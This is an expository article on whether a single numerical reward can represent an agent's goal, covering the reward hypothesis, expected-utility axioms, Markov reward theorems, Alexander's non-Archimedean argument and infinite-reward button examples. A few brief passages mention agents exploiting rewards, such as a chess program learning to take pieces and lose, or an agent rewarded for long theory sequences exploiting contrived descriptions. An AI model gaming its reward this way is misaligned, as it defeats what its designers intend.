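# Reinforcement learning where a single numerical reward cannot represent the goal

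## The standard model of reward and what it means to represent a goal faithfully

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents, which are programs or robots that act, observe what follows, and adjust their behavior to collect more of a numerical signal called the reward. In the standard model, the agent receives one real number at each step, and its only task is to maximize the expected sum of those numbers.

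Some goals seem hard to express as a single number. A doctor can often rank patient outcomes without being able to say how much better one is than the next. An engineer may regard one kind of accident as worse than any amount of lost output. Whether the standard model can represent such goals, given a better choice of numbers, depends on what a reward must preserve about a goal to represent it faithfully. There is a fairly exact answer, which builds on the theory of choice under uncertainty that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s.

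### Agent, environment and return

The usual vocabulary comes from the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (2018). The agent is whatever learns and makes decisions, and the environment is everything outside it. At each time step the agent observes the state of the environment and chooses an action. One step later it receives a reward and enters a new state. A policy is a rule that gives the agent an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The environment is a Markov decision process, or MDP, if the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this condition as a requirement that the state include everything about the past that affects the future, rather than as a restriction on the world.

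One of their examples is a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. It chooses its actions based only on whether its battery is high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go back to its base to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat during a search, someone has to rescue and recharge the robot, and the reward for that step is −3. To complete the example, suppose that a successful search yields two cans, and that a search on a low battery succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise runs the battery flat. Suppose also that the robot has a low battery and two steps left before the office closes.

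A cautious policy recharges when the battery is low and searches when it is high, so it earns 0 and then 2. A bold policy always searches. Its first step earns 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5 on average. At the second step, the battery is still low with probability 0.7 or freshly charged after a rescue with probability 0.3, so the average reward is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.95. The plain sum of rewards is therefore higher for the cautious policy, at 2 compared with an average of 1.45 for the bold one.

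Usually, though, the agent maximizes a discounted sum. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give the standard definition of this quantity, the return:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9 the cautious policy still wins, by 1.8 to 1.355. With γ = 0.3 the bold policy wins, by 0.785 to 0.6, and the switch comes at about γ = 0.48. The cans and the battery are the same in both cases, so the discount factor is part of the statement of the goal. One interpretation, from *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022), is that a discount of 0.9 has the same effect as a 10% chance, at every step, that the interaction ends. The field adopted a constant discount mostly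 for practical reasons, and Pitis (2019) points out in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* that nobody had established that it suits preferences in general.

### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that any goal or purpose "can be well thought of" as maximizing the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives over time. Sutton and Barto support it in their textbook chapter mainly with examples. A robot learning to walk gets a reward proportional to its forward motion. A robot in a maze gets −1 for every step it spends inside. A chess program gets +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. They warn against also rewarding the program for taking pieces, because it might learn to take pieces and lose the game.

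Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, pair the hypothesis with John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If McCarthy is right about intelligence and Sutton is right about goals, then a complete solution to reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence. No number of examples is enough to establish a claim with that consequence. The phrase "well thought of" is also so vague that the hypothesis is trivially true on one reading and quite demanding on another.

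### What a reward can keep and what it can lose

Suppose a designer has a goal in mind and wants a reward for it. Write A ≿ B if the designer thinks A at least as good as B, A ≻ B if A is strictly better, and A ~ B if the two are equally good. An outcome, here, is a whole history: everything that happens from the first step to the last. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. Then there are three things one might want from the reward:

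- It is outcome-faithful if the returns put the outcomes in the designer's order.
- It is lottery-faithful if the expected returns put all lotteries over outcomes in the designer's order. A policy and an environment together produce a lottery over histories, so a lottery-faithful reward ranks every pair of policies correctly in every environment.
- It is policy-faithful, for one known environment, if the policies with the highest expected return there are the ones the designer considers best.

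A lottery-faithful reward is also outcome-faithful and policy-faithful, since a guaranteed outcome is a lottery with probability 1 on that outcome. A reward can be outcome-faithful or policy-faithful without being lottery-faithful.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh consider three outcomes, with x ≻ y ≻ z, and observe that this order does not determine the choice between y and an even chance of x or z. For the can-collecting robot, x could be a day with forty cans, y a day with thirty, and z a day on which the robot falls down the stairs and breaks. The designer would rather have thirty cans for certain than toss a coin between forty cans and a broken robot. Returns of 10, 1 and 0 put the three days in the right order, but they give the coin toss an expected return of 5 against 1 for the safe day, so an agent with this reward will choose the coin toss. Returns of 10, 8 and 0 keep the same order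 and lead to the correct choice, because the safe day's return of 8 is higher than the coin toss's expected return of 5.

Policy-faithfulness is even easier to achieve. As Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note, if the goal is only that the agent follow one particular deterministic policy, a reward of +1 for each action that agrees with the policy and −1 for each action that does not is always enough. Under this reading, the hypothesis is true of any such goal. But this reward does not rank the actions that the policy rejects. Suppose the robot can take a carpeted corridor, which is best, a wet corridor, which slows it down a little, or the stairs, and the rewards are +1, −1 and −1. The robot learns to take the carpeted corridor while it is open, but once someone closes it, the reward gives no reason to prefer the wet corridor to the stairs.

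Pitis gives a less contrived example. An agent walks along a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths, and it can jump down a level but never climb back. Staying on the high path forever has a utility of 50, staying on the middle path 0 and staying on the low path 100. Pitis also assigns utilities to several routes that mix the paths, and nothing about the assignment looks irrational. Pitis proves that for any fixed discount factor γ below 1, exactly one reward keeps the best policy optimal and gives each choice its true value when followed by the best behavior. With γ = 0.9, that reward is −3 a step for staying on the high path and −2 a step for staying on the middle one. Staying on them forever is then worth −30 and −20 respectively, so the middle path ranks above the high path, reversing the designer's order. The same reversal occurs for every fixed γ in [0, 1).

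The reversal is harmless if the agent finds the best policy. Pitis worries about agents that never find it, which may be all agents in a complicated enough world. Such an agent could switch to a policy that earns more reward but that the designer likes less.

Bowling and colleagues object to defining goals through policies for a different reason. If the goal is "behave like this", someone has already worked out how to behave, and the agent only has to carry out instructions. On McCarthy's definition, that requires very little intelligence. They therefore define a goal as a preference over histories, which a designer can hold before knowing anything about the environment.

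More than one reward can represent the same goal. Skalse and colleagues treat two rewards as equivalent for a given purpose if whatever one wants to compute from them comes out the same. A well-known example is potential shaping, in which the designer picks any function Φ of states (zero at terminal states) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. Over a whole history, the added terms cancel except for the starting state's term, which no policy can influence. The new reward may look very different from the old one, but it has the same optimal policies in every MDP.

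### When an expected utility exists

Lottery-faithfulness, then, is the demanding standard. Von Neumann and Morgenstern found exactly which preferences can meet the central part of it, the part that concerns expected values. Write pA + (1 − p)B for the lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise (A and B may be lotteries themselves). Their theorem uses four axioms:

- Completeness: the designer can compare any two lotteries. For all A and B, A ≿ B or B ≿ A, or both.
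- Transitivity: comparisons chain together. If A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C.
- Independence: mixing in the same third possibility on both sides changes nothing. For all A, B and C and every p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≿ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C.
- Continuity: there is always a break-even point. If A ≿ B ≿ C, then for some p from 0 to 1, pA + (1 − p)C ~ B.

Completeness allows the designer to be indifferent between two outcomes, but not to have no view on how they compare. Bowling and colleagues illustrate independence with two coins that are equally likely to land heads. One gives an apple on heads and the other gives a banana; both give chocolate on tails. Someone who prefers apples to bananas should prefer the apple coin however the coins are weighted, because they differ only in what they give on heads. Continuity means that no outcome is so good or so bad that the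 designer would refuse every gamble involving it, however favorable the odds.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem states that a preference relation satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u, one real number for each outcome, such that

A ≿ B exactly when the expected value of u under A is at least its expected value under B.

The "if" direction can be checked directly. The other direction is proved by constructing the utilities, which Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh illustrate with a small example. The best outcome gets a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. For any outcome in between, continuity guarantees a probability p at which the designer is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and entering a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst with probability 1 − p. That p is the outcome's utility. If the robot's designer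 finds thirty cans for certain exactly as good as an 80% chance of forty cans and a 20% chance of a broken robot, the utility of thirty cans is 0.8, or 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. Independence then ensures that the designer's preferences between lotteries match the order of their expected utilities. So the information about how much better one outcome is than another, which a ranking of outcomes lacks, comes entirely from preferences about risk.

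The utility function is unique except for its zero point and unit. Replacing u with a + bu, for any b above 0, preserves every comparison, just as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit preserves the order of temperatures. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, conclude that a reward of 7 means nothing on its own. They compare rewards to the symbols of a language, and a reward's meaning lies in the preferences it helps express. The theorem is not in doubt, and *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) adds a proof of it in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step.

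### From one utility to a reward at each step

A utility function attaches one number to a whole history. Reinforcement learning needs a number at each step. Bowling and colleagues show that the four axioms already deliver one, in a sense. Let t be a single step of experience (a transition), h the history so far, and h·t the history with t added at the end. Define the reward for t as the change in utility that it brings:

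r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

When these differences are summed from start to finish, they cancel in pairs and leave the utility of the whole history minus that of the empty one. So a scalar reward exists for every goal that satisfies the four axioms, but that reward can depend on the whole history h. Suppose the designer of a coffee machine's serving routine assigns a utility of 0 to no cups, 1 to one cup, and 0.5 to two cups, because the second keeps the customer awake. The first cup then earns +1 and the second −0.5, although the machine takes the same step each time. Computing the reward therefore requires remembering earlier steps, and in general all of them, which a bounded agent or designer may not be able to do. Most algorithms instead assume a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

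In 2019, Pitis took the first step toward finding a further condition that guarantees a Markov reward by adding three axioms to the classical four. The most important, dynamic consistency, requires that if an agent ranks one plan above another before an action, it still does so after taking the action but before the environment responds. The result is a recursion in which the value of acting equals an immediate reward plus a multiple Γ(s, a) of the expected value of what follows. That multiple can vary with the state and action and can exceed 1, provided that future value is still discounted in the long run. The cliff utilities fit this recursion, although they do not fit any constant discount. Pitis applied the axioms to pairs of a state and a policy because a history alone does not show which risks the agent took without consequence.

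Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh return to finite histories and add only one axiom, memorylessness, which requires that two lotteries over futures compare in the same way whatever history led up to them. It yields u(t·h) = r(t) + m(t)u(h), where t·h is now the history that begins with t and continues with h, and m(t) is a positive multiplier. This is still a weak defense of the textbook model, because getting a plain sum of rewards, with every multiplier equal to 1, requires a stronger axiom, additivity. Additivity says that swapping the opening part of a history inside a larger gamble doesn't change any comparison.

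Bowling and colleagues brought these variants under one condition, temporal γ-indifference. It is easiest to see with γ = 1, where it reads

½(t·A) + ½B ~ ½(t·B) + ½A.

Let A be a splendid concert, B a dull lecture and t an hour in a queue. A fair coin decides between the concert and the lecture. In one arrangement the queue comes before the concert, and in the other it comes before the lecture. The axiom requires indifference between the two arrangements, because each event has the same probability in both and they differ only in which event the queue delays. This version of the axiom fails if the designer cares that the good event does not come late, or that the queue does not spoil the concert in particular.

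The general version lets delay matter, by a fixed proportion. For each transition t there is a number γ(t) from 0 to 1 such that, for all A and B,

1/(1+γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) B ~ 1/(1+γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) A.

The fractions only make the weights sum to 1. The formula means that putting t first multiplies the gap in value between A and B by γ(t). Suppose the concert is worth 10 and the lecture 2, and an hour in the queue is worth −1 and halves the value of whatever follows. The queue followed by the concert is then worth 4, and the queue followed by the lecture is worth 0. The gap falls from 8 to 4, and both sides of the formula equal 10/3.

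The Markov Reward Theorem of Bowling and colleagues states that preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and temporal γ-indifference if and only if there are a utility u, a Markov reward r and a discount γ(t) such that u represents the preferences in expectation, the empty history has a utility of 0, and

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

The main step of the proof is to substitute a history h for A and the empty history for B, take expected utilities on both sides, and multiply through by 1 + γ(t). Since the empty history has utility 0, this gives u(t·h) = u(t) + γ(t)u(h), where u(t), the utility of the one-step history, is the reward. A revised version of the paper comes with a formalization of the theorem in Lean 4.

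The equation also gives a test for goals that a Markov reward cannot represent. Doing the same thing twice gives u(t·t) = r(t) + γ(t)r(t), so the discount must equal u(t·t)/u(t) − 1 whenever u(t) is not zero. For the coffee machine this is 0.5/1 − 1 = −0.5, which is outside the allowed range, so no Markov reward on these transitions can reproduce the designer's preferences. For preferences that satisfy the axioms, Bowling and colleagues turn the same formula into an algorithm. It sorts single and doubled steps by preference, finds break-even points between the best and worst, then calculates the rewards and discounts.

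The theorem covers more than constant discounting. Setting γ(t) to 1 throughout gives total or average reward, and a γ(t) that keeps returning to 0 splits the task into separate episodes. To compare policies that run forever, Bowling and colleagues assume that one policy is at least as good as another if, from some point on, the histories it has produced so far are always at least as good. Abel and Ho stress that this is one of several reasonable conventions, and Pitis uses a different one. The result also holds when the designer observes more than the agent does and supplies the reward from outside.

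### Which goals satisfy the axioms

The theorem gives exact conditions for the reward hypothesis to hold, but it doesn't establish how many real goals meet them. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky documented that people often violate the axioms in practice. Bowling and colleagues reply that how people behave in pursuit of a goal is distinct from the goal itself. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't help if the goal itself violates an axiom. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that this may well happen, and that anyone who writes down a Markov reward has accepted all five axioms, knowingly or not. They doubt completeness in particular, because there may be no common measure for comparing happiness with justice, or a walk on the beach with a breakfast. They also point to the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people's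 aversion to risk conflicts with the independence axiom.

When a goal seems to resist a scalar reward, one can therefore look for the axiom that fails. Continuity fails when a designer will not accept any chance of a particular disaster in exchange for any ordinary gain, and a ranked list of utilities can then replace the single one. A limit on the expected total of a second quantity can violate both independence and continuity. Goals that depend on memory, like the coffee machine's, conflict with temporal γ-indifference, and some cannot be expressed by any Markov reward. Completeness fails when nobody can compare certain outcomes, and transitivity fails when policies beat one another in a circle. Graded outcomes, such as a doctor's ranking of recoveries, may pose a different problem. The doctor's preferences might satisfy all five axioms, but the grades record only the order of outcomes,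 and the choices between lotteries that would determine the distances between them are missing.

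## Rewarding songs and mathematical theories: the argument that real numbers cannot measure some rewards

The axioms of expected utility are conditions on a designer's preferences, but Alexander (2020), in *The Archimedean trap*, raises a difficulty with the real numbers themselves. If the outcomes of a task are structured differently from the real numbers, real-valued rewards will misdescribe them. Alexander compares this to a physicist who knows only the natural numbers and has to measure a rod longer than 1 and shorter than 2. The paper concludes that traditional reinforcement learning will probably not produce an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can take on the full range of tasks a person can.

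The mathematics in this argument is short and correct, but the steps from the examples to the mathematics and from the mathematics to AGI are much weaker.

### Songs, operations and theories

In Alexander's first example, an agent composes songs at a piano. It has one action for each key and one more, "stand and bow", which ends the song and earns applause that depends on the song's beauty. Suppose that beauty is objective, and that there is an endless series of songs x₀, x₁, x₂, …, each significantly more beautiful than the last. Suppose also that another song, y, is significantly more beautiful than all of them. Alexander claims that any real-valued rewards for these songs will mislead the agent.

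The surgical example starts from a 2017 survey in which Wirth and colleagues observed that a cancer treatment should avoid the patient's death above all else. They added that an infinitely negative reward breaks the usual algorithms, so designers have to pick an arbitrary finite penalty. Alexander imagines a robotic surgeon that can make an endless list of errors, each significantly worse than the one before, but all significantly less bad than killing the patient. The penalties must keep growing by a significant amount without ever coming near the penalty for death.

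Both examples depend on judgments that a reader might not share, so Alexander adds a third in which logic determines the ordering. An agent types out mathematical theories and receives applause according to their proof-theoretic strength, or tomatoes if a theory contradicts itself. A theory is a set of axioms and everything that follows from them. Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard theory of the whole numbers, with axioms for addition, multiplication and proof by induction. Logicians can code formulas and proofs as numbers, so they can state the claim that PA never leads to a contradiction as a claim about whole numbers, written Con(PA). Kurt Gödel proved that PA, if it is consistent, cannot prove Con(PA). The same holds for any consistent theory that includes enough arithmetic and whose axioms a machine could list.

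This gives a way to build stronger and stronger theories. Let x₀ be PA, let x₁ be x₀ together with Con(x₀), let x₂ be x₁ together with Con(x₁), and so on. Each theory proves that the one before it is consistent, which the earlier theory could not do, so each is strictly stronger than the last, as *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016) notes. Even the first step is a real gain, since no translation of PA + Con(PA) into the language of PA turns all its axioms into theorems of PA (*The Limits of Arithmetical Pluralism*, 2026). Now let y be PA together with the statement that the combined axioms of the whole sequence are consistent. Then y proves the consistency of every xᵢ, so y corresponds to the best song and the xᵢ to the lesser ones.

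Alexander mentions that logicians measure the strength of theories with ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. The most common version of that measure would not work for this task. Walsh (2021), in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, points out that it stays the same when one adds true statements from a class that includes Con(PA) to a theory. So every theory in Alexander's sequence would get the same score. The judge would have to use consistency strength instead, by which a theory T is no stronger than a theory U if the consistency of U implies the consistency of T.

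### A fixed gap and why the real numbers run out of room

Alexander's definitions require only a notion of one thing being significantly less than another, not addition or multiplication, so they apply to songs and theories as well as to numbers.

- A significantly-ordered structure is a collection X with an ordering ≪, where x ≪ x′ means that x is significantly less than x′.
- The structure is Archimedean if, for every endless sequence x₀ ≪ x₁ ≪ x₂ ≪ … in X and every y in X, there is some i for which y ≪ xᵢ.
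- A function f from X to the real numbers accurately measures the structure if there is a fixed number r > 0 such that, for all x and x′ in X, x ≪ x′ exactly when f(x) ≤ f(x′) − r.

The name comes from Archimedes, who assumed that a length added to itself enough times will exceed any other length. The number r is the smallest difference in reward that counts as significant, and it has to be the same everywhere on the scale.

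The real numbers have what Alexander calls the generalized Archimedean property. For any positive number r, if each number in an endless sequence x₀, x₁, x₂, … is at least r larger than the one before, then for every real number y some xᵢ is at least y + r. To prove this, suppose that for some y, every xᵢ is less than y + r. Then y + r is an upper bound for the sequence, and any nonempty set of real numbers with an upper bound has a least upper bound, z. Since z − r is smaller than z, it is not an upper bound, so some xᵢ is greater than z − r. The next number in the sequence is at least r larger than xᵢ, so it is greater than z, which contradicts z being an upper bound.

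Suppose reward is measured in claps, the gap is one clap, and the best song gets 1,000 claps. If x₀ gets none and every later song gets at least one more than the last, then x₁₀₀₁ gets at least 1,001 claps, which is more than the best song gets. If the best song gets a million claps instead, x₁₀₀₀₀₀₁ still gets more.

Alexander's main result, Proposition 5, follows directly. It states that no function to the real numbers accurately measures a non-Archimedean structure. Such a structure contains a sequence x₀ ≪ x₁ ≪ x₂ ≪ … and some y that is not significantly less than any xᵢ. An accurate f would map the sequence to real numbers that rise by at least r each time but never reach f(y) + r, which is impossible because the real numbers have the generalized Archimedean property. The same argument applies to the surgeon's case if we measure how bad each error is instead of how good.

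Specialists in measurement already knew this result. In 1956 Duncan Luce described a row of coffee cups, each with slightly more sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighboring cups, but anyone can tell the first from the last. Orderings like this, in which small differences do not register, are called semiorders. In *Unit representation of semiorders I*, Bouyssou and Pirlot (2021) note the well-known fact that a numerical representation with a constant positive threshold is impossible if a semiorder contains an endless chain of strict preferences bounded at both ends. They also give a new proof that such chains are the only obstacle when the semiorder's members can be listed one by one. Alexander's contribution was to notice what this might mean for rewards.

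### Real rewards that keep the order

Proposition 5 is about the gaps between rewards. If the rewards only need to put the songs in the right order, real numbers are enough. For example, if song xᵢ earns 1 − 1/2ⁱ and the best song, y, earns 1, then the series earns 0, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on. Every song earns more than the one before it and less than y.

This works for every song the agent could play, not only for one convenient series. A song is a finite string of key presses, so all possible songs can be listed, starting with the shortest. If the designer can rank any two of them consistently, with ties allowed, the designer can go down the list and give each new song a number between those of its nearest neighbors in the ranking so far, or the same number as a song it ties with. A suitable number always exists because there is another real number between any two. This produces an outcome-faithful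 reward, in the terms of the previous section. The same holds for any agent that produces its work in a finite number of steps from a finite set of actions.

Alexander writes that real-valued measurements of non-Archimedean structures will fail to reflect their "ordering relationships". That is true of the relation "significantly less than" with a fixed gap, but real numbers can preserve the plain order of the songs. They cannot preserve even the plain order of some other structures, such as Alexander's example of the sizes of infinite sets, because there are too many sizes. But an agent that types descriptions of sets could describe only countably many of them, and real numbers can preserve the order of countably many sizes.

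With whole-number rewards, by contrast, order alone would be enough to cause problems, because different whole numbers are at least 1 apart. Alexander and Pedersen (2021), in *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning*, used this fact to compare four versions of reinforcement learning, which differ in whether agents and environments may act at random. They showed that seven of the twelve possible conversions between versions cannot preserve which agent does better. By mixing two agents in different proportions, they obtained an endless rising series of expected totals with another total above them all. A conversion to a version without chance would have to match these with whole numbers, but no endless rising series of whole numbers stays below a whole number. This step fails if rewards can be fractions, because a series like 1 − 1/2ⁱ rises forever but stays below 1. Alexander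 and Pedersen did not know whether their result would still hold in that case.

The rewards 1 − 1/2ⁱ contain the information about which improvements are significant. Each song in the series halves the remaining distance to 1, so anyone who knows that an improvement is significant if it at least halves this distance can recover Alexander's ordering of these songs from their rewards. Whether the lost gap matters therefore depends on how the agent uses the rewards. A standard agent does not apply this rule. It adds and averages rewards, and both operations treat a difference of 0.01 as the same amount wherever it occurs.

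### When the gap matters

If an agent knows the exact reward of every song on a menu and plays one of them, the size of the differences between rewards does not matter. The agent picks the song with the highest reward, whether that reward is higher by one part in a billion or by a thousand.

Limiting the length of songs also removes the difficulty. If no song may have more than a thousand notes, there are finitely many songs, so the designer can number the grades of beauty 0, 1, 2 and so on up to the best song, with a gap of 1 between successive grades. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved in 1958 that every semiorder on a finite set has a representation with a fixed gap. Proposition 5 therefore applies only to tasks with no upper limit on what the agent may produce. Real tasks have limits, though a designer might not know them or want to build them into the reward.

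Lotteries are harder, because the answer depends on what "significantly" means. Suppose the designer would be indifferent between song x₁ for certain and a fair coin toss between x₀ and y, and that similar break-even points exist for the other songs. Then 1 − 1/2ⁱ may be the designer's utility function. If so, the songs still get better endlessly and y is still better than all of them, but the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms hold and a scalar reward ranks every lottery correctly.

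Now suppose the designer means something stronger, namely that every improvement in the series is worth at least as much as the first one. In terms of choices, a coin toss between xᵢ₊₁ and x₀ is always at least as good as a coin toss between xᵢ and x₁. If a utility function u existed, this would give

u(xᵢ₊₁) − u(xᵢ) ≥ u(x₁) − u(x₀)

for every i. The right-hand side is a fixed positive number, so the utilities would rise by at least that amount each time and eventually pass u(y), whatever it was. No real-valued utility can do the job, and one of the four axioms must fail. If the other three hold, it is continuity. Since y is better than song x₁₀₀₀₀₀₀, it is more than a million such steps above x₀, and a one-in-a-million chance of y is worth more than one sure step. The designer would therefore give up song x₁ for certain in exchange for a one-in-a-million chance of y with x₀ otherwise. The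 same argument works for one in a billion, and for any other chance above zero.

Few people care about music in that way. But some people say they follow the policy in the surgeon's version, where the designer would accept a certain minor error rather than any added chance of death. A later section discusses such disasters, which designers want to avoid no matter what else they give up. In both versions, the attitude to risk is what a scalar reward cannot represent. An endless series of better and better outcomes below a best one does not by itself imply that attitude, so Proposition 5 alone cannot show that a lottery-faithful reward is impossible.

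Adding rewards causes a similar problem. With the rewards above, one performance of y earns 1 and two performances of x₂ earn 1.5, so an agent that maximizes its total reward will play x₂ twice rather than y once. That may be right, since two good concerts may well be better than one superb one. But Alexander also cites John Stuart Mill, who held that competent judges would not give up some pleasures for any quantity of a lesser one. A plain sum of real numbers cannot represent that view, because however small the positive reward for the lesser pleasure, enough repetitions will add up to more than the reward for the higher one.

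Discounting partly solves this problem. With a discount factor of 0.9, an endless run of rewards that are all below 0.1 has a total below 1. So if the designer shrinks the lesser songs' rewards to 0.1 × (1 − 1/2ⁱ) and leaves y's at 1, one performance of y now is worth more than an endless run of lesser songs. But this fails if y is delayed long enough. After a delay of 22 steps, y's reward is worth 0.9²², or about 0.098, which is less than the 0.0999 for a single performance of x₁₀ now. Alexander's two-button example, which opens the next section, relies on this kind of delay.

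The shrinking differences between rewards do the most practical harm when the agent learns from noisy rewards. Suppose the applause for each song varies at random, and the agent estimates a song's reward by averaging over many performances. The number of performances it needs to tell two songs apart grows with the inverse square of the difference between their rewards. If song i has reward 1 − 1/2ⁱ, each difference between consecutive songs is half the one before, so each comparison takes four times as many performances as the last. Ten songs later, a comparison takes about a million times as many.

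A different scale would make the differences shrink more slowly. With rewards of i/(i + 1), the difference between x₁₀ and x₁₁ is 1/132 instead of 1/2,048. But the differences can't add up to more than the gap between the rewards of x₀ and y, so on any scale they must shrink toward zero. Alexander describes this as a general law of diminishing returns, in which the differences eventually become smaller than even tiny measurement errors. Computers also round 1 − 1/2⁵⁴ to exactly 1 in the usual 64-bit format for decimal numbers, so on the original scale the agent would receive the same reward for every song from x₅₄ onward as for the best song of all.

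### Are the examples too strange to count?

Alexander expects readers to doubt that musical beauty is objective, let alone non-Archimedean, and presents it only as a plausible case, listing it with moral value and machine intelligence among speculative examples. To answer this doubt, Alexander turns to mathematics, where readers can check the ordering themselves, and uses the running times of algorithms as an example alongside theories. An algorithm whose running time grows as n³ is significantly slower on large inputs than one whose time grows as n². An n⁴ algorithm is slower still, and a 2ⁿ algorithm is slower than all of these.

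A practical objection to rewarding theories is that no program can judge their strength, because no program can even decide in general whether a theory is consistent. Alexander answers this by requiring the agent to submit each theory with a proof of its consistency in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. A computer can check such a proof, and y and every theory in the sequence above have one.

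This answers half of the objection well. The judge knows when to punish the agent but not how much to reward it, since no program can decide for every pair of theories whether one proves the consistency of the other. Some pairs have no ranking at all. Walsh explains that the theories that come up in mathematical practice can be ranked by consistency strength, but that theories built with logical tricks need not be, and that nobody has found a precise definition of "natural" that would separate the two. The tricks can also make a theory seem deeper than it is. Alan Turing showed that a contrived description of the axioms allows a sequence of added consistency statements to prove any true claim of a certain simple form, such as Fermat's last theorem, just after its first infinite stage. The consistency statements contribute nothing to the proof, because the description already contains the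 answer. An agent that earned more reward for longer sequences could exploit this.

The other complaint is that the task is contrived, because nobody trains agents to write ever stronger extensions of arithmetic. Alexander compares the example to the proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. That proof also uses programs nobody would otherwise write, but it is still valid. Likewise, C++ templates, a feature of a common programming language, can in principle carry out any computation, and the proof of this uses very bizarre templates.

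The comparison is fair when applied to the reward hypothesis, which covers all goals. One strange goal is enough to refute it, provided that somebody could hold that goal and that the reward has to preserve the gaps. But the title of Alexander's paper predicts what a training method will produce, and an odd task that a method cannot represent is weak evidence about what it will achieve on ordinary ones. Similarly, no program solves the halting problem, yet people can still write programs that check nearly all the software they care about.

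### From representing a task to building an AGI

Alexander uses Proposition 5 to argue that traditional reinforcement learning will probably not lead to an AGI. The first premise is that an AGI should have no trouble at least understanding and attempting the theory-writing task, whether or not it does well. The second is that real-valued rewards, which traditional reinforcement learning uses, cannot represent that task accurately. Even if both premises are true, the conclusion needs a third, that an agent can attempt only those tasks whose values its training rewards could reproduce. Alexander does not argue for this third premise, and it is probably false.

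The missing premise can look obvious because the theory of reinforcement learning implies a much narrower sense of "attempt" than the one we use when a person attempts a mathematical problem. The theory defines a task as an environment that includes the rewards, so an agent built to receive real numbers cannot run in an environment with rewards of another kind. In the ordinary sense of "attempt", a student whose exams were all marked out of 20 can still learn about PA, Con(PA) and the rest of the sequence, and can try to write down a stronger theory than any of them.

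The same point applies to a machine taking a small quiz. In each round, the agent sees two different theories from the collection x₀, x₁, x₂, …, y, and it receives a reward of 1 for choosing the stronger and 0 for choosing the weaker. To win every round, it has to rank y above every xᵢ, so it has to learn an ordering that is not Archimedean. The agent's observations carry the structure of the task, and the rewards of 0 and 1 only mark its answers right or wrong.

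Much of the training of language models in mathematics follows this pattern. Developers give the model a reward of 1 if a checker accepts its answer or proof, and 0 if not. Such models can explain Gödel's theorem, write out PA + Con(PA) and continue the sequence, although a reward of 0 or 1 cannot represent degrees of strength. They are good evidence against the missing premise, since they attempt a task whose values their rewards could not measure. Their abilities do not show that numerical rewards alone would be enough for an AGI, because the models also learn a great deal by predicting text.

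A narrower criticism by Alexander and Pedersen still holds. David Silver and colleagues suggested that reinforcement learning will lead to AGI, but it is unclear which numbers they allowed as rewards, so Alexander and Pedersen ask which version of reinforcement learning they meant. Alexander's own paper is also more cautious than its title. It proposes either replacing numerical rewards with comparisons between pairs of actions or taking rewards from a larger number system, and it allows that other obstacles to AGI might remain after either change.

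The argument still has some force for an agent that can learn only from a numerical reward, such as the composing agent if it receives applause but no instructions or examples. If its songs can be any length and the applause is somewhat noisy, it will eventually reach a point in the series where the next song is significantly better but it cannot tell.

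## Two buttons, one with an infinite prize: rewards from larger number systems

One remedy for rewards that real numbers cannot represent is to use a larger number system that also has infinite and infinitely small numbers. Alexander motivates this remedy with an environment that has two buttons. Pressing the red button always earns a reward of 1. Pressing the blue button earns an infinite reward, ω, on the first, second, fourth, eighth and every later power-of-two press, and nothing on the others.

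The example answers the practical objection that it makes no difference whether the designer writes down a million or infinity, since an agent will learn to prefer a button worth a million to one worth 0.1.

### How a finite prize misleads the agent

Suppose the designer replaces ω with 1,000,000 and the agent maximizes the plain sum of its rewards. After blue press number 2¹⁹, or 524,288, the next prize takes another 524,288 presses. Red would earn only 524,288 in that time, so the agent should stay with blue. After press number 2²⁰, the next prize takes another 1,048,576 presses, and red earns more. Every later wait is longer, so the agent does best to press red from then on. But a designer who meant ω literally would prefer one more blue prize to any number of red presses.

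With discounting, the agent goes wrong much sooner. If the discount factor is 0.99, pressing red forever is worth 100. After blue press 512, the next prize is 512 presses away and has a discounted value of about 5,900. After press 1,024, the next prize is 1,024 presses away and is worth only about 34, so the agent switches to red. The break-even wait is about 917 presses. With an infinite prize, the agent would not switch, because 0.99¹⁰²³ × ω is still infinite.

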